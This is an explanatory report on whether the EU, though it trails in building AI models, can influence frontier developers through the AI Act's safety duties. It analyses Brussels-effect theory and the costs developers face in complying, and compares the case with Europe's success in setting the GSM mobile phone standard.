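# Can writing AI safety standards first give a lagging bloc leverage over frontier developers?

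## What standard-setting, leverage and a lagging bloc mean here

The European Union's AI Act puts safety duties on companies offering AI models in Europe, wherever they train them. Nearly all of the most capable models come from the United States and China, so the heaviest duties fall mostly on foreign firms. A developer in California that wants European customers can build every model to the European rules, prepare a separate version for Europe, keep a model out of Europe, or do the minimum and wait to see whether anyone enforces the law.

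In July 2025 the EU published a Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act. OpenAI and Anthropic signed it, as Chatham House reported in *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025). Google also signed but warned that the Code might slow AI development in Europe. Meta had not signed, and its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, complained of "over-reach".

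The EU trains few leading AI models, and these decisions are part of its attempt to influence the technology by writing binding rules before most other governments do. The European Commission's *State of the Digital Decade 2026* (2026) counts influence over the direction of the global digital transformation as part of "digital leadership" and lists regulation among the means. Whether the attempt succeeds depends on what developers do differently because of the rules, which signatures alone cannot show.

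### Two kinds of standard

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) define a standard narrowly, as a document that a recognised body approves by consensus and that sets rules, guidelines or characteristics for repeated use. Roberts and Ziosi use this definition in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*. In policy debates, people use the word more loosely to include requirements written by legislators. The AI Act's duties are standards only in this looser sense.

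A compatibility standard is a specification that lets products from different makers work together, so each user gains when others adopt it. Railway gauge is the textbook example. If two companies lay track of different widths, no train can run the whole route, so both have a reason to agree on one width.

A safety standard is a requirement that a product or its maker must meet to limit harm, and it works whether or not anyone else adopts it. For example, a developer that follows ISO/IEC 27001, a standard for information security, protects its own systems better even if every rival ignores it. The AI Act's duties on the makers of advanced models are also safety standards in this sense.

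Compatibility standards and safety standards spread for different reasons. Firms adopt compatibility standards with little prompting, Roberts and Ziosi explain, because a product that works with others reaches more buyers. A safety standard costs the firm that adopts it, while much of the benefit goes to other people, so adoption usually needs a push from law, reputation or customers. That push has been weak for AI. Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts on AI standards, who described low adoption of international standards, with a few exceptions such as ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how an organisation manages AI. Large customers can sometimes force a standard on their suppliers, but buyers of AI models are spread over so many industries that few have that power. Demand for compatibility standards is also low, because one company's model seldom has to work with another's. A region that writes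 AI safety rules first therefore cannot count on firms adopting them for the sake of compatibility.

Standards also differ in why people follow them. Industry bodies such as ISO, IEC and the engineers' association IEEE write voluntary standards. Companies and experts do most of the drafting, and the main test of a standard is whether the market adopts it (Kerry 2024, *Small yards, big tents*). Other standards spread through the market without a committee. The QWERTY keyboard, for example, was the usual layout for English typists long before any official body made it a standard. Legal requirements are binding whether or not they are popular.

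These routes often combine, as when a government gives a voluntary standard legal force by referring to it in a law. The EU's formal version of this is the harmonised standard, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A company that follows one is presumed to comply with the law. The AI Act also gives the Commission a limited power to write "common specifications" itself if the standards bodies fail to deliver.

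### Leverage, and how deep it goes

Leverage is the ability to make a developer do something it would not otherwise have done. If a company already tests whether each new model can help build biological weapons, and Europe then makes that test compulsory, the company complies fully without changing what it does. This is plausible because AI companies were publishing safety frameworks (policies on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they do if they find them) by 2024, a year before the Code existed. Conversely, a company might refuse to sign the Code but still test more than it used to because it expects questions from the regulator.

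Nobody can observe how the same developer would have acted without the rule. Researchers can instead compare its practice before and after the rule's date, its conduct in Europe and elsewhere, or companies under the rule with companies outside it. The developer's stated reasons also help a little. All of this evidence can mislead when something else changes at the same time, such as an American law, a demand from a big customer or a frightening incident.

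Leverage can also produce the wrong result. If a developer keeps a model out of Europe because of European rules, the rules have changed the developer's behavior, but the model is still the same and people everywhere else are using it.

Rules differ in how far they reach into a developer's work. At the shallowest level, a rule only makes the company write or hand over documents it would not otherwise have produced, such as technical descriptions, summaries of training data or reports on a model's risks. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, warns that the outcome could be only "paperwork that satisfies a legal requirement without generating actionable safety information".

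The next level is testing, where the developer runs an evaluation it would have skipped, runs one earlier than it otherwise would have, or lets outsiders examine the model. The level after that is release decisions, where the developer delays a launch, makes it conditional on added safeguards, restricts who may use the model, or withdraws the model.

At the deepest level, the company changes its training or alignment method, which is how it builds the model and gets it to behave as intended. European law does not obviously reach this far. The closest power Christoph lists is an order to reduce a risk, and a developer might comply by adding a filter around the finished model or tightening access controls, without changing the training.

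A shallow change can lead to a deeper one, as when a compulsory test reveals a danger that persuades the company to retrain. But deeper changes are harder for outsiders to see. A published document is dated, and anyone can compare its text with the last version. Training is close to invisible. In Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 were released without their training code, and the most capable were the least transparent.

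### How far behind Europe is, and how large a market

A lagging bloc is a country or group of countries whose firms are behind the leaders in the technology it wants to regulate. The AI Index's count of notable models gives a rough measure of the EU's position. In 2025 the United States produced 50, China 30, South Korea 5 and Europe 2. One of Europe's two models was French and the other British, so the EU produced only one.

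The data come from the research group Epoch AI, which selects models by hand for technical advances, historical importance or citations. The list is incomplete and grows as Epoch adds older models. An EU envoy's blueprint for industrial AI, delivered on 30 November 2026, gives higher totals for the leaders, with 59 for the United States and 35 for China, according to *追赶中美只需一年多？* (2026) on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网). Its figure for Europe, including Britain, is also 2. On either count, China trails the United States but is far ahead of the EU, and the United Kingdom's position is similar to the EU's.

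Europe also lags in computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records to estimate where the world's AI chips have gone since 2022. About 72% of the computing power went to the United States and about 10% to China, leaving less than a fifth for everyone else. *Compute Forecast*, part of the Europe 2031 scenario project, puts the current share of the whole continent, including Norway and Britain, at roughly 5%, down from 6 or 7% in early 2025. The European Commission puts the EU alone at 20% of world data-centre capacity, but that figure counts data centres of every kind, including those that run ordinary websites and office software.

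The envoy, Jim Hagemann Snabe, wants Europe's share of AI computing to rise from under 5% to 15% by 2030. He says the region has 12 to 18 months to act, B.T. reported in *Europa har 12 til 18 måneder til at komme med i AI-kapløbet* (2026). He also wants simpler rules and faster certification, Euronews reported in *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026). That request fits poorly with a strategy of leading by regulation.

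The EU is much stronger as a market. Its economy is worth about €18.9 trillion, based on the Commission's statement that €205.9 billion of public spending equals 1.09% of EU GDP. Europe 2031 puts the wider continent's share of world GDP at around a quarter, some five times its share of AI computing. The Commission also reports that 59% of EU citizens use AI tools in their private lives, and that the share of businesses using AI rose from 7.7% in 2021 to 20% in 2025. These figures are only a loose guide to bargaining power, which depends on how much revenue a particular developer would lose by staying out of the EU market.

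Leverage also depends on how much Europe would lose by shutting a developer out. The Commission says the EU depends heavily on a handful of foreign providers for the models that other AI products run on. *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026), a plan by a group of independent experts, treats guaranteed access to the best models as crucial, and focuses on access to foreign ones because a successful European project would cost so much. The EU can threaten to shut a developer out, but doing so would also harm its own citizens and companies.

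### The AI Act, the Code of Practice and the AI Office

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. Since 2 August 2025 it has placed duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and which other companies build into their own products. All of these providers must produce some documentation. The strictest duties fall on providers of the most capable models, which the Act calls "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". These providers must notify the Commission when they know they are developing such a model, and must assess and reduce its large-scale risks, such as its use in cyberattacks or loss of control over an advanced system.

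The Code of Practice translates those duties into more specific commitments on transparency, copyright and safety. Signing is voluntary, but the Act still binds companies that don't sign, and they must show compliance another way. The Commission has told them to expect more requests for information than signatories will receive. By July 2026 the signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral AI, as Soares (2026) reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. xAI, which develops the Grok models, had signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta had not signed.

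The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. For the first year that developers' duties applied, it could only talk with them. It gained the power to compel them on 2 August 2026 (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). The Office can demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and require a developer to reduce a risk. In the extreme case, it can have a model withdrawn from the European market. The Commission can impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts the maximum fine at more than €9 billion.

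The Office's resources are modest by comparison. Soares reported a staff of 145, with 38 in the AI safety team. The European Commission, in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, calls technical discussions with developers the Office's "first tool of choice" and keeps the formal powers for cases where these are not enough.

### The evidence and its weak points

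Economic theory can identify the conditions under which a company will apply one region's rules everywhere, a pattern known as the Brussels effect. Its predictions depend on costs, especially the cost of maintaining two versions of a product, and AI developers rarely publish these costs. The history of mobile phones and Wi-Fi is useful because the outcomes are known. But those contests were mainly about compatibility standards, which companies have a separate reason to adopt because their products need to work with others, and in mobile phones Europe had strong manufacturers. A success there may be weak evidence of what safety rules from a lagging region can achieve.

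Counts of the firms and governments that have adopted European-style rules directly measure how far those rules have spread. They are weaker evidence of what caused the spread, since two governments facing the same problem may write similar laws without copying each other. Developers' safety frameworks and model reports are more direct evidence of their work, and the documents' dates let researchers check what a company was doing before a rule arrived. However, the company under study wrote these documents, and a written commitment does not prove that anyone carried it out.

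Release decisions are easier to verify because anyone can check whether a model is on sale in Europe, but the reasons for them are harder to establish. A company that launches late in Europe may blame regulation when the actual cause was a shortage of computing capacity or an unfinished translation. Enforcement should offer the most direct test, because a developer's conduct could be compared before and after an order from the AI Office. But the Office has had its powers for only four months, and private discussions with developers leave little for outsiders to examine.

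## What economic theory predicts about rules written by one region

Compatibility standards spread mainly because of network effects. *Compatibility, Standardization, and Network Effects* (Gandal 2002) explains that a product has a network effect when its buyers benefit more as more people buy compatible products. Each new telephone subscriber, for example, gives every existing subscriber one more person to call. If a manufacturer's phones cannot connect to the network, its customers cannot call any of those subscribers, so the pressure to adopt the standard grows with every adoption.

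Scale adds to the pressure because when many manufacturers build to one specification, their suppliers can make parts in larger numbers and at lower cost, which makes the common standard cheaper to use. Users then become locked in, since switching even to a better standard would mean buying new equipment and learning to use it. *The Economics and Strategy of Standardization* links lock-in to the two problems that most occupy economists in this field: whether the market picks the more efficient of two rival standards, and whether it can later abandon an inefficient one. Its examples include the contest between VHS and Betamax video recorders. For a region promoting a compatibility standard, an early lead can therefore become permanent.

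Network effects and lock-in do almost nothing to sustain a safety standard. If a developer tests its models for the ability to help build biological weapons, its product does not become more useful when a rival runs the same test, and a rival that skips the test remains just as compatible with other products. The developer could also drop the test next year, and most customers would not notice.

A partial exception can arise when buyers treat wide acceptance of a product as a sign that it is safe. *Rational Incompatibility with International Product Standards*, a paper on technical product standards in international trade, gives food safety as an example. Each adoption then makes the next more attractive, much as a network effect would. But this works only if buyers know and care about the standard. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees described low adoption of AI standards, which suggests that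 few buyers do so far.

A region that writes a safety rule first therefore has to rely on access to its market and developers' commercial incentives instead. It can require developers to comply if they want to sell to buyers in the region. Developers will follow the rule elsewhere only if they find one compliant product cheaper, or better for business, than two different ones.

### Bradford's conditions for the Brussels effect

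The legal scholar Anu Bradford (2012), in *The Brussels Effect*, gave this process its name. People now use the phrase for several different things, and Greenleaf, in *EU AI Act*, separates four of them:

- EU law can apply directly to a foreign company whose actions have effects inside the EU.
- Another country's legislature can copy the EU's law.
- A company can choose to follow the EU's rule in places where no law requires it.
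- The EU can get its rules into treaties or international technical standards, which other countries then adopt.

Bradford's original idea, the de facto Brussels effect, is that companies voluntarily follow EU rules outside the EU. A Californian developer would be an example if it gave customers in Brazil or Japan the same treatment that the AI Act requires for its European customers. Following the Act only for European customers would not count, because the law already requires it.

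Bradford built on an older idea, the "California effect". California has a large market and tends to set strict consumer and environmental rules, and manufacturers that wanted to sell there sometimes found it cheaper to build everything to the Californian standard. *The European Union in a globalised world* (Bradford, 2021), an interview about her later book, lists five conditions for the same thing to happen globally.

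The region needs a consumer market too large for companies to ignore easily, the regulatory capacity to write and enforce rules, and the political will to make them strict. The rules must also apply to something inelastic, meaning something that cannot move away to escape them. Consumers meet this condition because 450 million people will not emigrate over AI rules, whereas capital can leave for another country when financial regulation becomes a burden.

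The last condition is non-divisibility, which means the company cannot or does not want to treat the region separately. Sometimes the obstacle is legal. Two global companies cannot merge in America and stay separate in Europe, so a European veto stops the whole deal. Sometimes it is technical, as when a service handles everyone's data through one system. Perhaps most often it is economic, because separate production loses economies of scale. Bradford adds reputation as another obstacle, since a company may not want to tell some customers that it protects them less well than Europeans.

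None of the five conditions requires the region to make the product, so a lagging bloc with enough buyers can meet them. This is the main theoretical support for the EU's strategy. Bradford (2014) argues in *Exporting Standards* that when the conditions hold, "the more stringent regulator prevails" even against an equally large power that disagrees. A company that meets the strictest rule usually also meets the laxer ones. This reasoning fails when two governments make contradictory demands, because no single product can satisfy both.

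### Five determinants for AI

*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) adapts Bradford's theory to AI. Its five determinants are favourable market properties, stringency, regulatory capacity, inelastic demand and the cost of differentiation (offering one version in the regulated market and another elsewhere).

Siegmann and Anderljung distinguish the absolute size of a region's market from its relative size. Absolute size determines whether a company stays in the market, while relative size affects what it does elsewhere, because a company with most of its customers outside Europe has more to lose by giving them a product designed for European law. They estimate that the EU makes up at least 15% of the world AI market, based on its shares of AI spending, software sales and GDP. For a region's rules to spread, the industry must also consist of companies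 that sell across borders. European chemical rules spread widely because chemical companies trade worldwide, while European rules for metals did not, because most metal companies sell close to home.

Stringency matters because a rule can change what companies do abroad only if it is stricter in some respect than the rules there. Regulatory capacity includes the expertise to write rules that companies can follow at reasonable cost. The Commission's draft of the AI Act raised some doubt about that expertise because it required training data to be "free of errors and complete", which is close to impossible.

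Siegmann and Anderljung broaden Bradford's idea of inelasticity to cover how much sales would fall, both inside and outside the EU, if compliance made a product more expensive or worse. Inside the EU, every competitor has to follow the same rule, so customers have few ways around it. Outside, the compliant product competes with non-compliant ones, so a developer could lose many customers over a small drop in quality.

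When a region writes its rule first, other governments have an incentive to keep their later rules compatible, and companies have already paid the fixed cost of meeting the early one. If a second government then adopts a similar rule, companies have fewer places where they may sell a non-compliant version. A region that regulates after a stricter rival adds little, because companies already meet its requirements.

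Their forecast calls for more caution than their framework because they published it in August 2022 and based it on the Commission's draft of April 2021, which contained no specific duties for general-purpose models. ChatGPT appeared three months after publication, and the EU then rewrote much of the law. Under the draft, they thought a de facto effect was likely for medical devices and for duties such as risk management and record-keeping, but unlikely for outright bans, since a company can keep selling a banned product elsewhere. For foundation models, the large models on which other companies build products, they expected an effect in some cases, depending partly on whether the final law covered such models and on how early in development a company would have to separate its European version.

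### Early forking

Siegmann and Anderljung describe AI development as a sequence of steps. A developer designs a system, gathers data and trains a model on it. The developer may then fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller, more specific set of examples. After testing the model, the developer makes it available to customers through an app or another interface. A developer that wants two versions must split this process somewhere. "Early forking" means splitting it near the beginning, so the developer must do most of the later work twice.

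If a rule requires developers to tell people that they are talking to a chatbot, a developer can create a separate European version late in the process, by adding a line of text for users with European internet addresses and changing nothing else. Tesla did something similar with cars when it used a software update to limit Autopilot's capabilities in Europe but not elsewhere. A rule about training data can require much earlier changes, because if an existing model's data don't comply, the developer may have to collect new data and train again from the start.

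Two training runs take about twice the computing power of one and divide the time of scarce engineers. Siegmann and Anderljung noted that the computing used to train leading models had doubled about every six months since around 2010, so the cost of a second run was rising fast. They concluded that if a developer decides to make a compliant version at all, having to split versions before training pushes it towards a single version for the whole world.

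The text of a rule does not always show how early in development a company must split off a separate European version. Siegmann and Anderljung treated how far fine-tuning and output filters can change a finished model's behaviour as an open empirical question. The answer matters greatly for alignment rules, because if a developer can comply by fine-tuning a model it has already trained, the European version costs little extra, even though the rule appears to be about training.

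Some companies already run separate versions of their products for different markets, so adding another difference costs them little. Mok, in *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?*, notes that many countries now want models trained on their own languages and under their own data rules. The more developers divide their products to meet these demands, the less reason they have to extend a European rule to everyone.

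### A small cost model

The developer's choice depends on four amounts of money over the same period, say a year:

- M is what the developer earns from the bloc before paying for compliance.
- F is the cost of making a compliant product in the first place.
- D is the extra cost of keeping a separate regional version. It includes duplicated work, the effort of identifying which customers are European, and separate documentation.
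- L is the cost of applying the rule worldwide. It includes running costs that grow with the number of customers, and sales lost abroad because the product is dearer or less useful.

The developer leaves if M is less than F plus the smaller of D and L. Otherwise it stays, complying worldwide if L is less than D and only locally if D is less than L. Only the smaller of D and L matters because, as Siegmann and Anderljung note, a company decides whether to stay and how to comply at the same time, so it needs only one profitable way of staying.

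Three cases show how the result changes with the type of rule. The figures are invented and in billions of euros, and M is 3 in every case.

| Rule | F | D | L | Cheapest way to stay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.05 | Worldwide compliance |
| Output filter | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.10 | Local compliance |
| Change to training | 0.2 | 4 | 5 | 4.2 | Exit |

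Suppose European rules require a developer to write a technical report on its model, filter some requests, and follow a rule about training. The report applies wherever the model is sold, and keeping separate documentation for other markets would only add work. The filter annoys some customers by blocking harmless requests, so the developer turns it on only in Europe. The training rule would force the developer either to train a second model or to sell a weaker one worldwide, and either option would cost more than the European market is worth to it.

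Because D is high, rules on training are therefore the hardest to avoid by making two versions and the most likely to cause exit. A separate European version would cost too much, so the developer must either change its model everywhere or leave Europe, depending on L. If the new training method worked almost as well as the old one, so that L was 0.5 instead of 5, staying would cost 0.7, and the developer would follow the European rule in training its model for the whole world. A lagging bloc could therefore change how a frontier developer builds its models, but only where the safer method costs little in sales elsewhere.

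The bloc's share of the developer's profits limits how much worldwide compliance it can demand. Suppose Europe supplies 15% of the developer's profits, or 3 billion, and other places supply the remaining 17 billion. In the training case, the developer can spend at most 2.8 billion on worldwide compliance before it would do better to leave Europe. That is about 16% of its profits outside Europe. If Europe supplied only 5% of the same total, the limit would be about 4%. A bloc can therefore demand less worldwide compliance as its share of the market shrinks.

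Testing resembles documentation more than training. When a developer sells one model everywhere, a safety test of that model covers every market. But the developer could still respond to a bad result in only one region, for example by adding a filter for Europe and releasing the model unchanged elsewhere.

Worldwide compliance alone is no sign of leverage, since F is close to zero for a developer that already writes the required report.

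### Delay, bluffing, fines and retaliation

The cost model assumes that the developer chooses only once, knows every figure when it chooses, and obeys the law if it stays in the market. Any of these assumptions may be wrong.

A developer can launch in other markets first and take on the European costs later, as Siegmann and Anderljung expected some companies to do. With M at 3 billion a year, each month of waiting costs the developer 250 million, more than twice the total cost of the filter rule. Cost alone therefore cannot explain a long delay over a cheap requirement, though confusion about what the law requires might. Waiting makes more sense for the training rule, because research could lower the cost or lawmakers could soften the rule. Delay also weakens any worldwide effect, because by the time a compliant version is ready for Europe, customers elsewhere are using a different one and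 the developer has already paid much of the cost of splitting its product.

A developer can bluff because only it knows its own costs. It has a reason to exaggerate them, since lawmakers who fear losing a product may weaken the rule. In May 2023, while the EU institutions were still negotiating the AI Act, OpenAI's chief executive suggested that the company might withdraw ChatGPT from Europe. *The Brussels Side-Effect* (Almada and Radu, 2024) reports that he dropped the threat the same week. He may have received reassurances, so this does not prove he was bluffing, but it shows how easily a company can make such a threat. Actually withholding a product is much better evidence of high costs.

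A developer can also stay in the market, break the rule and risk a fine. Suppose its worldwide turnover is 50 billion and the fine is 3% of that, or 1.5 billion. If it sees a one-in-ten chance of being fined, the expected penalty is 150 million. Complying with the filter rule costs 100 million, so the developer complies, though only just. In the training case, complying costs 4.2 billion and leaving means giving up 3 billion, so breaking the rule would be cheaper than either even if the fine were certain.

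The prediction of exit therefore holds only if the bloc can fine the developer repeatedly or order its model off the market. The AI Office has the power to order a model off the market. Lawsuits and the loss of nervous corporate customers could also make open defiance more expensive. But Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism*, expects fines under the AI Act only after a long exchange in which the company can respond and correct the problem. European privacy law is a discouraging precedent. Siegmann and Anderljung cite a 2021 finding by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties that 98% of major cases referred to Ireland, where many American technology companies have their European headquarters, remained unresolved.

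A developer's home government can retaliate against another region's rules. By August 2025, Crum reports, pressure from the Trump administration and complaints from European companies and politicians had led the European Commission to consider pausing the AI Act's implementation. Bradford's 2014 view that foreign governments could do little about European rules now looks too confident. Bradford reasoned that a government that dislikes strict regulation gains nothing by writing even stricter rules of its own, and that sanctions were an imperfect weapon.

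Retaliation by another government makes enforcement more expensive for the bloc without changing the developer's cost of complying. A developer that expects the bloc to back down can discount the threatened penalty. A lagging bloc is especially exposed because the other government might restrict access to the models the bloc depends on.

### Objections to the form of the Act

Almada and Radu accept much of this reasoning. Working from the nearly final text of February 2024, they found that the most capable general-purpose models met Bradford's conditions fairly well. The EU's rules for these models were stricter than those elsewhere. A developer could not easily dispute that its model was covered, because the law uses external criteria such as the computing power used in training. Few companies could afford to build such models, and smaller firms that built on them could not produce a European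 version of the underlying model themselves.

Almada and Radu worry about which parts of European policy would spread. The EU can legislate only where its member states have given it the power, and protecting fundamental rights is not enough by itself to justify a law. The drafters therefore relied mainly on the EU's power to harmonise the single market, and modelled the Act on product-safety law, which treats a risk as the likelihood of a harm multiplied by its severity. That method suits a machine that might crush someone's hand much better than it suits damage to privacy or democracy, which may be impossible to measure or may build up from many small acts.

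The Act also states many requirements in abstract terms, which developers and private standards bodies have to turn into technical measures. If companies everywhere then treat compliance as proof that a system respects people's rights, concerns outside the product-safety framework will get less attention. Governments with few technical experts may copy the same gaps into their own laws. The EU would then have spread its rules abroad in a way that weakened the values behind them. Almada and Radu saw this already happening at the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries, where the EU pressed for an AI treaty compatible with its Act.

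One reply, which Almada and Radu also make, is that other countries do not share the EU's legal limits and can add laws on rights. They think the effect on companies is more likely than governments copying the gaps. The objection is also weaker for frontier safety, because a model that helps someone attack a power grid threatens the kind of physical harm that product-safety law exists to prevent, even if nobody can yet calculate the likelihood with confidence. Almada and Radu's point about abstract requirements is harder to answer, because developers that decide what a safety duty means can choose a meaning that suits them.

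Crum doubts that Europe will set a single world standard. He prefers a theory called experimentalist governance, developed by the political scientists Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin. In this theory, several governments face a shared problem and none knows the best solution. Each tries something, watches the others and copies what seems to work, so the EU learns from other governments as much as they learn from it.

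Crum thinks AI fits this picture for two main reasons. First, earlier European digital rules spread through a few giant internet platforms with strong network effects, whereas customers can switch AI models fairly easily and companies can adapt AI applications to each country. Second, other governments would struggle to copy the whole AI Act. It consists largely of procedures, leaves many of the actual standards for later, and has national authorities supervise most high-risk applications while the AI Office supervises general-purpose models.

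The point about dividing products is convincing for applications but much less so for frontier models. A hiring tool can have French and Brazilian versions that run on the same model, but dividing the model itself would require its developer to pay for a second training run. Easy switching between models makes leaving Europe more costly, because rivals will take the abandoned customers and may keep them. It also makes worldwide compliance more costly if the rule makes the product worse, because customers abroad can switch too.

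A company can cheaply extend procedures to its operations worldwide, even though a foreign parliament may find them hard to copy. Duties to document and test an AI model are the ones the cost model predicts companies will follow worldwide. Crum's argument is therefore stronger against the de jure Brussels effect, in which other governments copy EU rules, than against the de facto one, in which companies apply those rules worldwide.

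Experimentalism captures developers' role in working out what the AI Act's requirements mean. The cost model leaves this out because F, D and L are the costs of a requirement that is already written. A developer that can steer a rule towards its existing practice can comply at almost no cost, and can then follow the rule worldwide without changing how it builds or tests anything.

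## GSM: how Europe made a mobile phone standard the world adopted

GSM is the European standard for second-generation mobile phones, the first generation to carry calls digitally. Work on it began in 1982, commercial networks opened in 1992, and by 2006 it had more than two billion users. *Standards in wireless telephone networks* (Gandal, Salant and Waverman, 2003) reports that many people count GSM among the great successes of European telecommunications policy, then questions that view.

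GSM was a compatibility standard, so it had network effects, which an AI safety rule lacks. Even so, besides a written specification, GSM needed radio spectrum that governments reserved for it, operators that had promised to buy it, and manufacturers that could build it.

### Incompatible national networks

Bell Laboratories in the United States developed the cellular network in the 1970s, and the first analogue standard based on it, AMPS, spread across North America. In Europe, Britain and Austria adapted the American system, the Nordic countries built their own, called NMT, and France and Germany each developed a national one (Hillebrand, Rosenbrock and Hauser, *The Creation of Standards for Global Mobile Communication*, 2013). As a result, travellers could not use one phone across Europe, and small production runs kept phones expensive. At the end of 1993, analogue networks had only 7.4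 million users in Western Europe, fewer than one person in forty.

Governments had encouraged this fragmentation. Philippe Dupuis, who led the French delegation in the GSM negotiations, recalls in *Operators' cooperation in early GSM standardisation* (2007) that most operators were state-owned monopolies that also acted as regulators and protected their national equipment makers.

In 1979 a world radio conference opened frequencies around 900 megahertz (MHz) to mobile services, which gave European countries a chance to start again. Three years later the Dutch operator warned CEPT, the association of European postal and telephone administrations, that countries would soon fill the band with incompatible systems and lose the last chance of the century to build a common one. CEPT set up a working group, the Groupe Spécial Mobile, whose initials became the name of the standard.

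Few people expected much from the GSM project. CEPT's members rarely reached unanimity and followed its voluntary standards poorly, according to *The Road To GSM* (Haug, 2007). Thomas Haug, who chaired the GSM group for its first ten years, remembers doubts about the project even inside the telephone administrations. The project's prospects improved in 1984, when France and Germany dropped a joint analogue system and committed to whatever standard the group produced.

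### The choice of radio technology in 1987

The group needed a way for many phones to share the same frequencies, and by early 1987 it had two digital designs to choose from. In the narrowband design, eight callers took turns transmitting in short bursts on one fairly narrow channel. The French manufacturer Alcatel promoted a wideband design, which used much broader channels. Dupuis says Alcatel's design gave good results but was largely proprietary, whereas most members of the group had contributed to the narrowband one.

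Some members also had money at stake. The narrowband design let Sweden's state operator reuse its analogue mast sites, while other designs needed smaller cells and therefore new sites (Arnold, Good and Segerpalm, *The GSM Story*, 2008).

At a meeting in Madeira in February 1987, 13 delegations favoured narrowband, while France and Germany opposed it. The two governments spent the next three months trying to join the majority. According to *All agreed*, the equipment maker Ericsson's company history, Alcatel stopped resisting because of a seminar in Brussels that April, where the head of Alcatel's mobile technology division saw that the others would go ahead without it. On 19 May the ministers of Britain, France, Germany and Italy signed an agreement in Bonn. It committed operators in all four countries to cooperate on a single standard and offer commercial service by 1991, according to the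 Science Museum's *Official UK copy of the Bonn GSM mobile phone agreement, 1987*.

The French minister won a guarantee that every phone would support frequency hopping, in which a phone keeps changing channels so that no caller is stuck on a bad one. Dupuis believes that without this feature GSM would soon have lost to CDMA, a rival American technology that separates callers by code. The British won a call for operators to sign a commitment to the new system that sounded binding. This commitment became the GSM memorandum.

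Engineers then wrote about 3,000 pages of specifications in time for operators to invite bids in 1988, and about 5,000 by 1990. They covered the entire system, whereas North American cellular standards of the time usually covered only the radio link. Because all the operators used the same specifications, their networks could work together, and each could buy equipment from several manufacturers. The operators also ordered a common simulator to test whether phones met the standard.

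### Reserved spectrum and committed buyers

The Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive 87/372/EEC* (1987) required member states to reserve two 9 MHz bands of spectrum by 1 January 1991 for a pan-European digital mobile service. They also had to plan for the service to take over two full 25 MHz bands as demand grew. There was a real risk that other systems would occupy this spectrum, because Britain and the Nordic countries had already started analogue services near 900 MHz.

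The directive describes a digital service that follows "a common specification" and that customers from one member state can use in another, but it does not mention GSM. Legislators therefore required governments to clear the frequencies but left engineers to choose the technology that would use them. A non-binding companion recommendation, reproduced on the Swedish legal site lagen.nu, asked for service to start by 1991.

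Operators committed to buying GSM equipment. On 7 September 1987, 15 of them from 13 countries signed a memorandum of understanding in Copenhagen, by the count in *Global Mobile Communication is 20 years old* (2007), published by the GSMA, the industry association that grew out of the memorandum. Stephen Temple, the British official who led the drafting, told Ericsson's historians that the signatories promised to build their next networks to the agreed standard and open them in 1991. This gave manufacturers a market to plan for and a deadline.

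Before the memorandum, a company developing GSM chips or base stations risked spending years on a specification that operators would then ignore, as they had often ignored CEPT's earlier standards. Afterwards, it knew who the customers were and when they would need equipment. In autumn 1988 operators signed ten contracts for network equipment, which Hillebrand and his co-authors describe as the point of no return.

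In *GSM MOU* (2007), Temple credits the memorandum, but also governments that licensed two competing operators per country on condition that they backed GSM, and companies that subsidised handsets. He singles out Mannesmann, a new German operator, for pushing manufacturers to produce phones. Mannesmann "had no other choice", since it had no analogue network to fall back on. Dupuis makes a similar point about France and Germany, whose manufacturers had blocked the British and Nordic analogue systems at home, so the mobile market in both countries was still almost untouched when GSM arrived.

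The participants disagree about how much the European Commission helped. Temple lists the spectrum directive among the causes of success, while Dupuis says the Commission "did not help much" because its experts doubted that the group would reach agreement or that digital technology would work. Both could be right, since the Commission could help clear spectrum without believing in a particular design. But all these men helped build GSM and were looking back on a success, so each had some reason to stress the part he knew best.

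In *The GSM standard*, the academic Pelkmans (2001) attributes GSM's adoption in Europe mainly to governance, meaning the coordination of many public and private bodies at different levels. This fits how power was divided, since the Community could reserve frequencies but could not design a phone, and the engineers who wrote the specification could not make operators adopt it. A single success cannot show which contribution was indispensable, though CEPT's earlier record suggests that a specification alone would probably have failed.

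### From 13 networks to two billion users

The promised opening date slipped slightly. GSM systems were running at an exhibition in 1991, but commercial service began in January 1992 with the Finnish operator Radiolinja, according to Tech Insider's *GSM Milestones*. By the end of that year 13 networks were operating. Hillebrand (2007), in *Milestones of the GSM/UMTS Development*, records what followed:

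| Year | Users | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 1 million | Telstra of Australia becomes the first signatory from outside Europe |
| 1995 | 10 million | 100 networks in 60 countries; first American network |
| 1998 | 100 million | More than 100 countries |
| 2000 | Over 400 million | |
| 2006 | Over 2 billion | |

The directive bound only member states, so no European law required Telstra or an American operator to choose GSM. Operators outside Europe could buy a working system from several competing suppliers, and their customers could use the same phone when travelling. Temple says network equipment suppliers led the marketing abroad, country by country. He also thinks roaming made GSM a "must have" for business customers.

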